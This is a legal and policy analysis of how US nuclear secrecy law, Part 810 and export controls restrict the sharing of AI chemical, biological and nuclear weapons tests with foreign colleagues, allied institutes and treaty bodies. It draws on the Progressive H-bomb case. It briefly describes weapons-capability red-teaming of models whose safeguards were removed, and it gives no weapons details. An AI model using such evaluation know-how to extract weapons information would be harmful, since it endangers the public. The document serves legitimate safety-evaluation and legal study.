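# Nuclear secrecy law and export controls as barriers to sharing AI weapons tests across borders

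## What an AI weapons test contains and who might need to see it

Companies that develop large AI models test, usually before release, whether the models can help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Several governments run institutes that do the same. This is called CBRN testing, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and the results inform decisions about which safeguards a model gets and who may use it. To find out whether a model can provide dangerous information, a tester has to ask for it and know the right answer. A good test therefore tends to contain the sort of information that states keep from foreigners under nuclear secrecy laws and export controls. The law may forbid an American company to share a test with a British employee, or two governments to share tests for checking each other's models.

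Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, describes such testing in some detail in its 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1. The company uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as over the lower threshold, though it says it is hard to be sure, and as below the higher one. Anthropic bases these judgments on long sessions in which specialists try to get weapons help from the model ("red teaming") and on tests that a computer runs and scores.

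### The parts of a test

An AI weapons test is made up of test items, each consisting of a question or task, its reference answer, its grading guide and any attached material. The simplest items are multiple choice. In the chemical test in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each input consists of a short task description, a question, four options labelled A to D and the cue "Answer:". The reference answer is a single letter. A model that picks the reference letter on k of N questions has an accuracy of 100 × k/N percent, with no partial credit. The report notes that a high score shows knowledge but does not by itself demonstrate an operational weapons capability.

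Longer tasks come closer to what a weapon-maker would have to do. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless example in detail. The prompt asks for a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA by a standard method. The model gets a command line, biology software, web search and a simulator of the robot. It submits a script, and a second program checks whether the script runs and whether the volumes, reagents and incubation are right. The team also paid biologists to attempt the same tasks so that the models' scores could be compared with people's. On the robot task, the biologists averaged 0.20 out of 1, while some models got everything right on every run.

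Six parts matter for the law.

| Part | What it is | Can it hold weapons information? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question or task, with any attached files | Sometimes: a precise question can give away a fact by assuming it |
| Reference answer | What the tester counts as correct | Yes, whenever the question goes to the heart of a weapon |
| Grading guide | The criteria for full, partial or no credit | Yes, and often more than the reference answer |
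| Expert notes | Drafts, sources and comments from the specialists who wrote and reviewed the item | Yes |
| Model transcript | The full record of what the model received, did and answered | Yes, if the model does well; nobody knows beforehand |
| Final score | A number, or a pass or fail | Rarely |

Grading guides vary in how much they would help someone build a weapon. Anthropic's specialists rated the model on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts in the world could offer. Anthropic prints this scale in full, and it would be of no use to anyone building a weapon. A guide for a specific open-ended question is more sensitive because it has to list the steps a correct answer includes and the errors that would ruin it. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests AI models there, writes questions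 and answer guidance together. It typically puts them through two or three rounds in which people or AI systems attempt the questions and reviewers then refine both. The better this work goes, the closer the guide comes to a set of checked instructions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guidance post from the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, acknowledges that effective tests may need "detailed question-answer pairs of how to make weapons".

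The transcript is harder to handle because its content depends on the model. Testers often use a version whose safeguards the developer has removed, as Anthropic did for its red teaming, because a model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is. On the most sensitive task in ABC-Bench, three leading models refused every sample. A model's answer may be wrong, or it may be usable even though it appears in no textbook and no one on the test team could have written it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes an experiment by the Law Reform Institute, a US legal policy group. With help from a specialist in US arms export rules, the group asked public models from four leading US developers plain questions, without trying to get round their safeguards. Every model produced information that those rules would probably cover in at least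 one category of military goods. The group did not build anything to check the answers, so the experiment does not show how much of the information would work.

Testing also produces many transcripts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to keep complete logs of both the model under test and any second model that acts as judge. A judge's log is likely to repeat the answer alongside the grading criteria, so one sensitive item can end up in several files.

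Scores are the easiest part of a test to share, and developers routinely publish them. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks. The company considers any score above 0.80 notable. Nuclear results have been an exception. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, tested Claude models for nuclear risks in a top secret computing environment. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic did not disclose the findings because the work was sensitive.

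### Who might need to see it

The recipient of a test may be a foreign colleague in the same office. Under US export rules, showing certain weapons-related information to a "foreign person" inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's own country. The term broadly covers anyone who is not a US citizen, lawful permanent resident or protected refugee, and any foreign or international body. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of an American in a Manhattan office who shares prompts containing controlled biological information with a Canadian, which is legally an export to Canada. Such cases are not unusual, because many of the leading biosecurity specialists are foreign nationals. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* adds that a CBRN test can release controlled information to whoever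 runs it, so a foreign employee can receive some without opening the answer key.

The next party that might need to see a test is an allied government's institute. UK AISI has tested American models before release, and its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A British tester may want the American questions, or may bring British questions and want access to the American model. The US government asked developers to withhold that access for a time, then reversed course, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In both cases, the test produces a transcript that both sides have reason to keep.

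A foreign developer might also need the test, to find out during training whether its own model is becoming dangerous. Sharing the test with a developer creates a problem even where the law allows the transfer, because the questions can end up in the model's training data. The model may then recall the answers, so its score no longer shows how it would do on fresh questions. The Canadian guidance proposes holding back a large share of any test set for this reason alone.

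The last group that might need to see a test is an international secretariat, the permanent staff of some future treaty body on AI. Its employees would come from many countries, perhaps including rivals of the state that wrote the questions, and most of them would be foreigners to any given member state. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) singles out CBRN testing as an area where cooperation could leak sensitive national security information to a rival.

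Testers already have practices for limiting who sees sensitive test material. The Canadian guidance would give different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developers of the tested model. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety test, keeps its high-risk prompts and the most severe responses out of public repositories. Researchers who want them must state their purpose, their affiliation and how they will handle the data. These rules assume that whoever holds the test is free to choose who sees it, but a legislature may have already decided who can see weapons information.

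### Why a shared test matters

Suppose several states agree to restrict AI models that can help build a biological weapon. They could define the covered models by size or by the computing power used in training, which they can measure without knowing any biology. If they define them by what the models can do, they need a test that each party can run, or whose result each party can at least trust. No such test is generally accepted yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed US federal framework, objects that the framework's provisions depend on measuring CBRN capability, which still lacks agreed evaluation methods.

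Sharing the questions alone would not be enough. Under the international network's guidance, results are comparable only if testers use the same scoring criteria, grading guides and graders. The grading guide is one of the most sensitive parts of the package, so to get comparable results, a state would have to share what it is least willing to hand over. The members' joint work has begun in areas other than weapons. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), an exercise led by Britain, Singapore and Japan, lists leakage of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity as its problem areas.

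At present, it is hard for the parties to trust each other's scores without seeing the tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examines the description of a private set of 33 bioweapons questions that Anthropic used on an earlier model, and finds that readers cannot tell whether the questions ask for simple facts or for something harder. It recommends printing an example question, redacted if necessary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard with 28 criteria for chemical and biological tests, starts from the premise that published reports often give outsiders too little information to vouch for a test's quality.

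Anthropic's own report shows how little outsiders can learn from a score alone. One of its automated tests asks a model to design DNA fragments that get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic plans to retire the test because its scoring can reject approaches that might work and can pass designs that would not yield a functioning virus. An outsider who saw only the score could not have discovered these flaws. Human graders also disagree. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 level with a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero.

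Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), they could show that a particular private model took a specified test and got the stated result, while keeping its parameters and training data hidden. That would answer the worry that a developer has lied about the run, but someone would still have to vouch for the quality of the questions.

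Two other ideas are meant to avoid the problem. A stand-in test uses only material that can be shared, and is meant to predict how a model would do on material that can't. Its value depends on how closely the two sets of scores correlate, which only someone with access to both can check. The other idea, an information barrier, comes from nuclear arms control, where equipment and procedures are used to measure a secret object and show an inspector only a yes or a no. An AI version would let a foreign inspector learn whether a model had passed without seeing any questions.

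### Three kinds of legal barrier

The laws that stand in the way differ most in who decides that a piece of information is off limits.

In the familiar kind of secrecy, an authorized official judges that disclosing a document would damage national security and marks it as secret. The same government can later reverse that decision. In AI testing, this kind of secrecy mostly applies to questions written by a government, or by a company with access to government secrets. It normally doesn't apply to questions that a company writes from published literature.

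In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapons information secret without anyone having to decide to classify it. The Act's category of Restricted Data covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material for energy. This information stays secret unless the government declassifies it. Under the doctrine known as "born secret", it is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A company could therefore create secret information by writing a good enough nuclear question, even if it had never seen classified material. Another category, Formerly Restricted Data, is also still classified, despite its name. It consists mostly of information on the military use of nuclear weapons that officials have moved out of the Restricted Data category. The Act requires a particular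 kind of treaty-like arrangement, called an agreement for cooperation, before Restricted Data may go to another state.

Export controls can apply to unclassified information, and they are the barrier that chemical and biological test items are most likely to meet. In the US, the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods and know-how with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military ones. "Controlled information" here means both "technology" under the EAR and "technical data" under the ITAR. Either set of rules may require a license before such information goes to a foreign person, unless a standing permission applies (a "license exception" under the EAR or an "exemption" under the ITAR). Both exclude much of what is already public. But as Bloomfield and his co-authors point out,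 a company's confidential test results would generally not qualify as public, so a tester who keeps the material private for safety also leaves it open to export controls.

One round of CBRN testing can run into all of these barriers. The statute covers nuclear questions, the export rules cover biological ones, and an official may have classified anything a weapons laboratory contributed. Bloomfield and his co-authors estimate that an export authorization can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish testing within weeks. In a letter to the White House science office, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), requested general authorizations for exports and deemed exports in CBRN safety work, or confirmation that companies do not need them, so that vetted staff could do the testing without applying for a license each time.

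## How the US Atomic Energy Act treats a nuclear test question

For a nuclear test item, the first law to check is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Congress defined Restricted Data by subject, and the definition has three limbs. According to a glossary entry, the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category takes in all information on:

1. designing, making or using atomic weapons;
2. producing special nuclear material;
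3. using that material to generate energy.

The definition excludes only what the government has declassified or moved to another category. It has no exception for facts an author found in a library or worked out alone, or for statements that turn out to be wrong.

### Why Congress made the category so broad

The scheme dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Quist recounts in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of US secrecy rules, that Senator McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information". Legislators had trouble separating the two. They already worried that the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak, and early in 1946 they learned of Soviet spying on atomic work in the United States and Canada. In the end they put nearly all atomic information into one category. They allowed the new Atomic Energy Commission, the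 civilian agency that took over the bomb program from the Army, to publish only what would not adversely affect "the common defense and security".

Congress replaced the Act in 1954, when industry wanted to build power reactors and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology with friendly countries. The new definition mentioned weapon design for the first time but otherwise changed little. The test for release changed more, as the Commission could now declassify anything it could publish without "undue risk". Quist regards this as a looser standard that leaves more room for judgment. The Commission's classification powers passed to the Department of Energy in 1977, so "Commission" in these parts of the statute now means the department.

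Decades of declassification have since made much of the subject public. Read literally, the third limb covers how every nuclear power station works, yet textbooks on reactors are legal. The department sets out its current position in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (10 CFR Part 1045), which lists six areas that officials presume to be Restricted Data and fourteen that they presume to be unclassified.

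The first list includes detailed designs and functional descriptions of nuclear explosives, even retired ones, and details of critical steps in producing nuclear material. It also includes the properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if those properties are mainly useful for weapon design. The second list includes basic physics and chemistry, civilian reactors, the general effects of nuclear weapons and general descriptions of how nuclear material is made. The civilian reactor entry excludes uranium enrichment technology.

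A test writer could use these lists to roughly sort a question bank. A question about why reactors need a moderator is on the safe side, but one about which step makes a particular enrichment process work probably is not. However, officials may depart from the lists in a given case.

### How information leaves the category

Information usually stops being Restricted Data through declassification. The section of the U.S. Code headed *Policy of Commission* and those after it require the Department of Energy to review Restricted Data continuously and release whatever it can without undue risk. Under Part 1045, officials review their classification guides, the detailed lists of what is secret, at least once every five years. The Defense Department must agree before information that mainly concerns the military use of weapons is declassified, and the President settles any disagreement.

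Many ordinary government secrets expire on a set date, but documents containing Restricted Data never do. A leak does not end the secrecy either, even if anyone can find the information online. If the leak is authoritative or credible enough, an official will consider declassifying the information, but it remains Restricted Data until it is declassified. Test writers who work from open sources may therefore find material that is still legally secret.

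The two departments may also move information on the military use of weapons into Formerly Restricted Data, if the ordinary system for defense secrets can protect it. Quist explains that military personnel can then see it with their normal clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* quotes an Energy Department official who said in 2010 that the category held "some of the most sensitive design information", including information on arming, fuzing and the controls that prevent unauthorized use. The Energy Secretary asked Congress in 2011 for the power to move design information back into Restricted Data, and Congress granted it in 2013.

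The transfer to the Formerly Restricted Data category makes little difference to a tester who wants to share an item abroad. The Department of Energy's *Formerly Restricted Data* glossary entry confirms that the limits on sending Restricted Data to other countries and regional defense organizations also apply to this category. Sharing the item therefore requires an agreement for cooperation, which the President has to authorize and a company cannot make for itself.

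The Act's definition of Restricted Data covers foreign as well as American nuclear secrets, so a spy's report on a foreign enrichment plant can be Restricted Data. If intelligence work requires it, the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence may jointly remove such information from that category, and it becomes Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) explains that this material had no name or special marking before 2010, though it may be the same as or similar to US weapons information. It stops being secret in this category when the department declassifies the comparable American information.

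The foreign category excludes some material, including information on the British and Canadian programs and, in general, any assessment that relies on American Restricted Data. The Act allows Formerly Restricted Data to go abroad only under an agreement for cooperation, but its provision on foreign programs does not expressly set that condition. A test question about another state's program could therefore be easier to share with an ally than one about American weapons, though the intelligence agencies would still have their own secrecy rules.

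### What the offenses require

The main offenses are in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* and the sections that follow it, including *Receipt of Restricted Data*. The offenses differ mainly in what the person must have known or intended.

| Section | Conduct | State of mind | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Giving Restricted Data to anyone | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison |
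| 2274(b) | Giving Restricted Data to anyone | Reason to believe that someone will use it for either purpose | Ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| 2275 | Acquiring Restricted Data | The same intent as in 2274(a) | Life in prison |
| 2276 | Removing, altering or destroying certain records that contain Restricted Data | The same intent as in 2274(a) | Life in prison |
| 2277 | Giving Restricted Data to an unauthorized person, if the giver is or was a federal employee, service member, contractor or licensee, or works or worked for a contractor or licensee | Knowing, or having reason to believe, both that it is Restricted Data and that the recipient is unauthorized | A $12,500 fine |

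A safety tester is unlikely to intend to injure the United States. The "reason to believe" standard is a more realistic worry, because it also covers an advantage to "any foreign nation", with no exception for allies. Suppose an American tester sends a secret item to a British institute so that Britain can test models better. A prosecutor could argue that the tester had reason to expect an advantage to Britain. The defense would presumably reply that Congress did not have a safer AI model in mind when it wrote "advantage". Neither argument is obviously hopeless. Even giving the item to an American colleague can be enough if the tester has reason to believe that it will end up being used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage.

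Unlike section 2277, section 2274 also does not expressly require that the person know the material is Restricted Data. A court might well read that requirement into section 2274 because the penalties are so severe. Until one does, an honest mistake about whether an item is secret is a weaker defense than it may seem.

Section 2277 carries only a small fine, but it applies to contractors of any federal agency, not just nuclear ones, and to their present and former employees. It therefore probably covers an AI company that sells software to the government, along with staff who have never seen a secret document. The government would only need to show that an employee knowingly passed Restricted Data to someone the employee had reason to believe was unauthorized. It would not need to show any harm, or any benefit to a foreign state.

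Part 1045 also limits what people with authorized access can say about published information that is or may be Restricted Data. They must not confirm that it is secret or accurate, or add to it. The department reasons that a comment from someone who knows can do more damage than the publication did. This "no comment" rule creates a particular problem for answer keys.

The Attorney General can also ask a court, under section 2280 of the U.S. Code, for an injunction against anyone who has broken the Act or is about to. The government used this power against The Progressive magazine in 1979, in a case that raised the question of whether the Constitution allows such injunctions. If a company is about to send a test abroad, the government may be more likely to seek an injunction than to prosecute, because it would not have to prove intent.

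### When a private author writes the question

Part 1045 complicates the born-secret doctrine. Officials presume that new information within the definition is classified until the Director of the department's Office of Classification decides. To classify it, the Director has to find that its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defense and security. The Director considers, among other things:

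- how widely known the information already is;
- whether it would significantly help an adversary, or help terrorists, to build a weapon;
- whether publication would harm foreign relations;
- what the public would gain from publication.

If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the Director cannot classify the information.

Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can make the decision for information that someone in the United States generates privately, without a government contract. They must make it in writing and cannot delegate it. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, though the notice need not reveal any details.

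A company could take this to mean that its physicist's question is not Restricted Data until the Secretary signs something. The government could answer that the question was secret all along and that the signature only confirms it. Quist, writing about an earlier version of the rule, gives the government's side some support. Quist argues that the Act lets officials remove information from the category but never add it, because Congress already decided what belongs there when it defined the category. Quist also questions whether the Act allows officials to leave information unclassified merely because they have significant doubts. If Quist is right, the department cannot use a regulation to narrow what Congress made secret.

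The company's reading does explain why the department would reserve the decision for its two most senior officials. It seems a respectable legal argument, but relying on it does not guarantee that a company will avoid being taken to court.

The formal procedure has little history of use. Quist dates the first decision under it to June 2001, when the Secretary ruled that certain private information on SILEX, a way of separating isotopes with lasers, was Restricted Data. In earlier decades the government relied mostly on informal requests, which private parties mostly followed. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on uranium centrifuges at the Commission's request. An AI company that gets a call from the department may face similar pressure, regardless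 of how the rule should be read.

The rule might not last. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have made Part 1045 expire after five years unless the department extended it. After objections, the department withdrew that measure on July 9, 2026, but left a substantively identical proposal pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data* shows that the requirement for a written decision from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary was still in force on August 10. If Part 1045 did expire, the Restricted Data category would remain because Congress created it by statute, but private authors would lose the written-decision requirement, which is their best argument that an item isn't secret yet.

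### How an author can ask for a ruling

Part 1045 gives an author several ways to find out whether a test item is classified, but none is ideal for a company on a release schedule.

The clearest route is review before publication. Anyone who wants to publish material that may contain Restricted Data must first have the Office of Classification or another authorized official review it. The rule sets no deadline for this review. A prepublication process is also poorly suited to a weapons test, because the company usually wants to keep the test private.

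Material that will stay private also needs review by a "Restricted Data Derivative Classifier", a specially trained person who compares documents against the government's classification guides. Agencies and their contractors have these classifiers, but an AI company without nuclear contracts probably does not. Until the review, the holder is supposed to protect the material at the highest classification it might receive.

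If a classifier cannot find a guide that fits, the question goes to the Director, who has 30 days to check whether existing guidance covers it and 90 days to report any new determination. These are the firmest deadlines available, but the request must come through the official who manages Restricted Data for a government agency. A company with an agency partner could ask the agency to submit the request. A company without one can write to the Director with questions about policies and procedures, and the Director will make "every effort" to reply within 60 days.

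Anyone may also propose that the department declassify something. The proposal must be in writing and describe the information. People with access to Restricted Data must send it through secure channels, but the rule doesn't require this of the general public, who are unlikely to have such channels. An uncleared physicist who wants to ask whether something is a nuclear secret could therefore end up describing it in a letter sent by mail. Only people who already have access can formally challenge a classification, which gives them a right of appeal.

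Asking also carries a risk. A company that learns the item is secret can no longer claim that it had no reason to believe so, and it may lose the item. Quist points out that a person without a clearance could create Restricted Data and then not be allowed to possess it. A company might therefore prefer not to ask, and the law does little to change that incentive.

### Rules on unclassified nuclear information

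An item that passes all these checks may still meet two sets of rules on information that is not classified.

Section 2168 of the U.S. Code lets the Energy Secretary restrict some unclassified information about atomic energy defense programs, known as Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information. It covers the design of nuclear facilities, the security of facilities and material, and declassified weapon designs. The Secretary must first find that release could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by significantly increasing the likelihood of illegal weapons production, theft or sabotage. The restrictions must be the minimum needed. Violators face civil penalties of up to $100,000 per violation and possible criminal penalties.

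The department's implementing rule, as published by FindLaw, covers only "certain unclassified Government information", so it does not apply to a question that a company writes on its own from public literature. If a nuclear laboratory gives the company background documents, however, the restriction could extend to questions based on them.

The second set of rules is 10 CFR Part 810, which NNSA administers. Under section 57b of the Atomic Energy Act, Americans may not take part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material abroad unless an agreement for cooperation or the Energy Secretary authorizes it. Part 810 applies this restriction to technology and technical assistance, including technology a company shares with a foreign national inside the United States. A general authorization covers most civilian reactor technology for many friendly countries, including Britain.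 Enrichment and reprocessing, the two routes to bomb material, need a specific authorization for every country.

Part 810 does not apply to publicly available information or to the results of fundamental research. It also concerns the making of nuclear material, so a question purely about bomb design falls under the Restricted Data rules instead. The test questions most likely to fall under Part 810 are those on enrichment or reprocessing whose answers go beyond the published literature. The rule regulates transfers of technology, and a detailed enough answer could count as technology even if the recipient only wants to grade a model with it. This weakens the argument a company could make that sending a question to a testing institute, which doesn't produce nuclear material, assists no one's nuclear program.

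### One question, two authors

Suppose a physicist at an American AI company writes a question about why one component of a nuclear weapon has to work in a particular way. The physicist has never held a clearance and uses only journal articles, textbooks and declassified reports. None of these contains the full answer, so the physicist works it out from three published facts. The company has no government contract and wants to send the question to a British institute.

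The answer concerns weapon design, so it falls within the first limb. The government has released whatever the declassified reports contain, but the physicist's conclusion is new. Part 1045 expressly allows a classifier to treat two or more unclassified facts as classified when their combination reveals something secret. If one of the articles was based on a leak, the leaked information may never have been declassified.

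Whether the answer is already secret depends on the unresolved argument over the Secretary's signature. If a decision had to be made, the criteria would probably favor the company when any competent physicist could see the answer, and the government when the answer corrects a mistake repeated throughout the public literature. This is a problem for the company because the second kind of question makes a much better test.

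If the answer is Restricted Data, the company cannot lawfully send it to Britain on its own authority. Even if the United States has an agreement for cooperation with the British government, only the federal government has the power to share data under it. If the answer is not Restricted Data, the two rules on unclassified nuclear information probably would not stop the transfer, because the company wrote the item itself and the item does not concern the production of nuclear material. Ordinary export controls might still stop it.

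Suppose a cleared scientist at a nuclear weapons laboratory writes the same question and answer, word for word. The scientist's work belongs to the government, so nobody needs the Secretary's signature. A classifier can compare the item with existing guides, and if a guide covers the point, the answer is Restricted Data. The scientist is also bound by the "no comment" rule. A laboratory scientist who marks an answer as correct confirms to readers that it is right, which may itself be secret, whereas the company physicist's mark shows only what an outsider believes.

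The parts of the item do not all have the same status, and the author makes a difference to each.

| Part | Company physicist | Laboratory scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Probably not covered if it repeats only declassified facts; possibly covered if it assumes an unpublished one | Needs review even if every fact is public, because the choice of question can show what matters in a real weapon |
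| Answer | Within the definition if it goes beyond declassified information, with its status disputed until the Secretary rules | Restricted Data if a guide covers it; a mark of "correct" can confirm a published claim |
| Transcript | Unknown until the model has answered | Also unknown, and the grader's marks can show which parts of the answer are right |
| Score | Almost certainly not covered | Usually not covered alone, but may confirm an answer if the questions and responses are public |

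The transcript is the hardest part for the company, which may have no one on staff who can tell whether the model has produced anything both new and correct. The definition has no accuracy requirement, so a wrong answer about weapon design is still information about weapon design. A wrong answer is less likely to cause undue risk, but only someone who knows it is wrong can rule it out on that ground, and most of those people have clearances. People also dispute whether text that no human wrote can be born secret at all.

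Under Part 1045, officials may also classify a large collection of unclassified items if their selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value. A thorough bank of nuclear questions could meet that test, even if each question would be harmless alone. The rule forbids marking individual portions of a document that is classified for this reason, so a foreign partner could not ask for only the parts marked unclassified. If only particular answers are secret, a laboratory could in principle put the answer key in a separate classified addendum, as the rule encourages, and share the prompts once a reviewer had cleared them.

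Readers can learn something about the model from a score, but normally nothing about a weapon. The exception is when a cleared grader scores a public set of responses. A perfect score would then show that every response was correct, and results for each question would show which ones were. Reporting only a total score for a large set of secret questions avoids most of this problem, because a reader who knows only that a model got 62 percent cannot work out the answer to any question.

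## The Progressive case and whether text written by AI can be born secret

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the main court case on whether a private author can create Restricted Data from public information. For about six months, the government kept a magazine from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. The case matters for AI because a language model can also combine scattered public facts into something new.

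### Howard Morland's article

The Progressive was a left-wing political monthly in Wisconsin with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former air force captain, to write about secrecy in the nuclear weapons program. Morland had taken only a few undergraduate science courses, according to *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), an account of the case by four physicists who sided with the magazine.

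Morland (2005) described his research in a talk at a law school symposium. The research started with a hint from a student at a physics seminar in Alabama. Morland compared drawings in two encyclopedias, took the unclassified tours of six of the seven factories that made bomb components, and interviewed scientists. He made sense of what he had gathered when a veteran of the wartime bomb project looked at one of the encyclopedia drawings and mentioned something it lacked. Calling his sources public is slightly generous, since at least one useful hint came from a person who had worked on weapons. Morland also hoped to provoke a test case on whether the Atomic Energy Act was constitutional.

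The four physicists read a draft before the government did. They found that it contained serious errors and none of the numbers someone would need to build the weapon. Some of the ideas were new to them, but they thought any competent physicist who worked on the problem would probably arrive at them. Another reader, George Rathjens of MIT, urged the magazine not to publish and sent a draft to the Department of Energy.

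On February 27, 1979, the department received the article from the editors themselves, who asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data. They telephoned the magazine, then visited, and offered to help rewrite the secret passages. The magazine declined, and the government sued on March 8.

### Judge Warren's injunction

The case went to Robert Warren, a federal district judge in Milwaukee, who issued a temporary restraining order the next day. He then granted a preliminary injunction, which holds until a full trial, and gave his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979). To get the injunction, the government had to show that it was reasonably likely to win and that it would suffer irreparable harm without the order. Warren also had to consider the public interest and weigh the possible harm to each side.

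The government conceded that some of Morland's facts were public, but argued that public information can become secret when someone collects and combines it, if the result threatens immediate, direct and irreparable harm to the country. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had published on the hydrogen bomb, swore that the design concepts in the article did not appear in the public literature. The defendants answered that any diligent person could find the material, and that other countries already had it or could get it.

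Judge Warren found concepts in the article that were vital to the bomb and that he could not find in public sources. He also gave weight to the author's skill, because even where the facts were public, someone had to recognize the relevant ones and ask the right questions. His example was the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine. Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster by steering it away from dead ends.

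The harder issue was the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. American courts presume that a "prior restraint", an order that stops someone from publishing, is unconstitutional. In 1931 the Supreme Court had suggested a narrow exception for information such as the location of troops in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren said the Progressive case was different because the Pentagon Papers covered old events, the government had shown little harm from their release beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute forbade publishing them.

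Warren then reasoned that wrongly granting an injunction would seriously damage press freedom, though a later court could correct the mistake, whereas wrongly refusing one could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He therefore placed the article within the wartime exception, and added that the harm would have justified an injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act.

### How the government's case collapsed

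In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a 1956 weapons report on an open shelf in the library at Los Alamos. The government had declassified it by mistake. Government lawyers argued that a reader would need Morland's article to make sense of the report, and Warren left the injunction in place.

Meanwhile, the government itself had disclosed in public affidavits that Morland's description was essentially correct, if incomplete. DeVolpi and colleagues complained to a senator that no outsider could have known this. They argue that without official confirmation, the article would have been of almost no use to another country. The department responded to their letter by classifying it, and a student newspaper then printed it. The department's current "no comment" rule is meant to prevent this kind of confirmation.

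Morland later published a full page of corrections to the article, and says some of the errors were in the ideas the government had tried to suppress.

The case ended after Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had run a design-your-own-H-bomb contest as a hobby, described the bomb in a letter to another senator without having seen Morland's description. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on September 16, 1979, a few days after the appeals court had heard arguments. The government withdrew its case, saying the letter had already revealed the secret. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) is a one-word dismissal, dated October 1. The Progressive ran the article unaltered in November, and a year later the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

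Commentators disagree about how much of a precedent the case set. Parker (2009) holds in the encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still offers precedent for classification decisions. DeVolpi and colleagues think the precedent "is yet to be established". The second view seems closer to the legal position. Another judge may find Warren's reasoning persuasive but need not follow it, and Warren found only that publication would "likely" break the law. No appeals court decided whether a private person's own deductions can be secret by statute. The case also left open whether the government could punish an author after publication, which raises different constitutional questions from an injunction.

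The Progressive case does show what a company could expect in practice. The government got a restraining order within a day of suing and kept the article out of print for half a year. Morland and the editors could not see the secret evidence because they refused security clearances, which would have restricted what they could say. Morland learned only after the case ended which three concepts the government considered secret.

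### The argument that AI output can be Restricted Data

In *AI "Born Secret"?*, a post for a Princeton University technology policy center, Zhang and Henderson apply the Progressive case to language models. They argue that a model's output may well communicate Restricted Data if it explains how to build a nuclear bomb. They see a high chance of liability even if the model only combined public sources.

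They treat open and closed models differently. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can filter its outputs, so perhaps only the outputs could be born secret. With an open model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's behavior, and filtering is extremely difficult. If people can retrieve nuclear secrets from those weights, some or all of the weights might have been secret from the moment training put the information there, and nobody could recall them after release.

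Zhang and Henderson also cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using public information. They write that the government classified his paper and made it illegal to distribute. Time reports that the government had to classify it and that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap Phillips.

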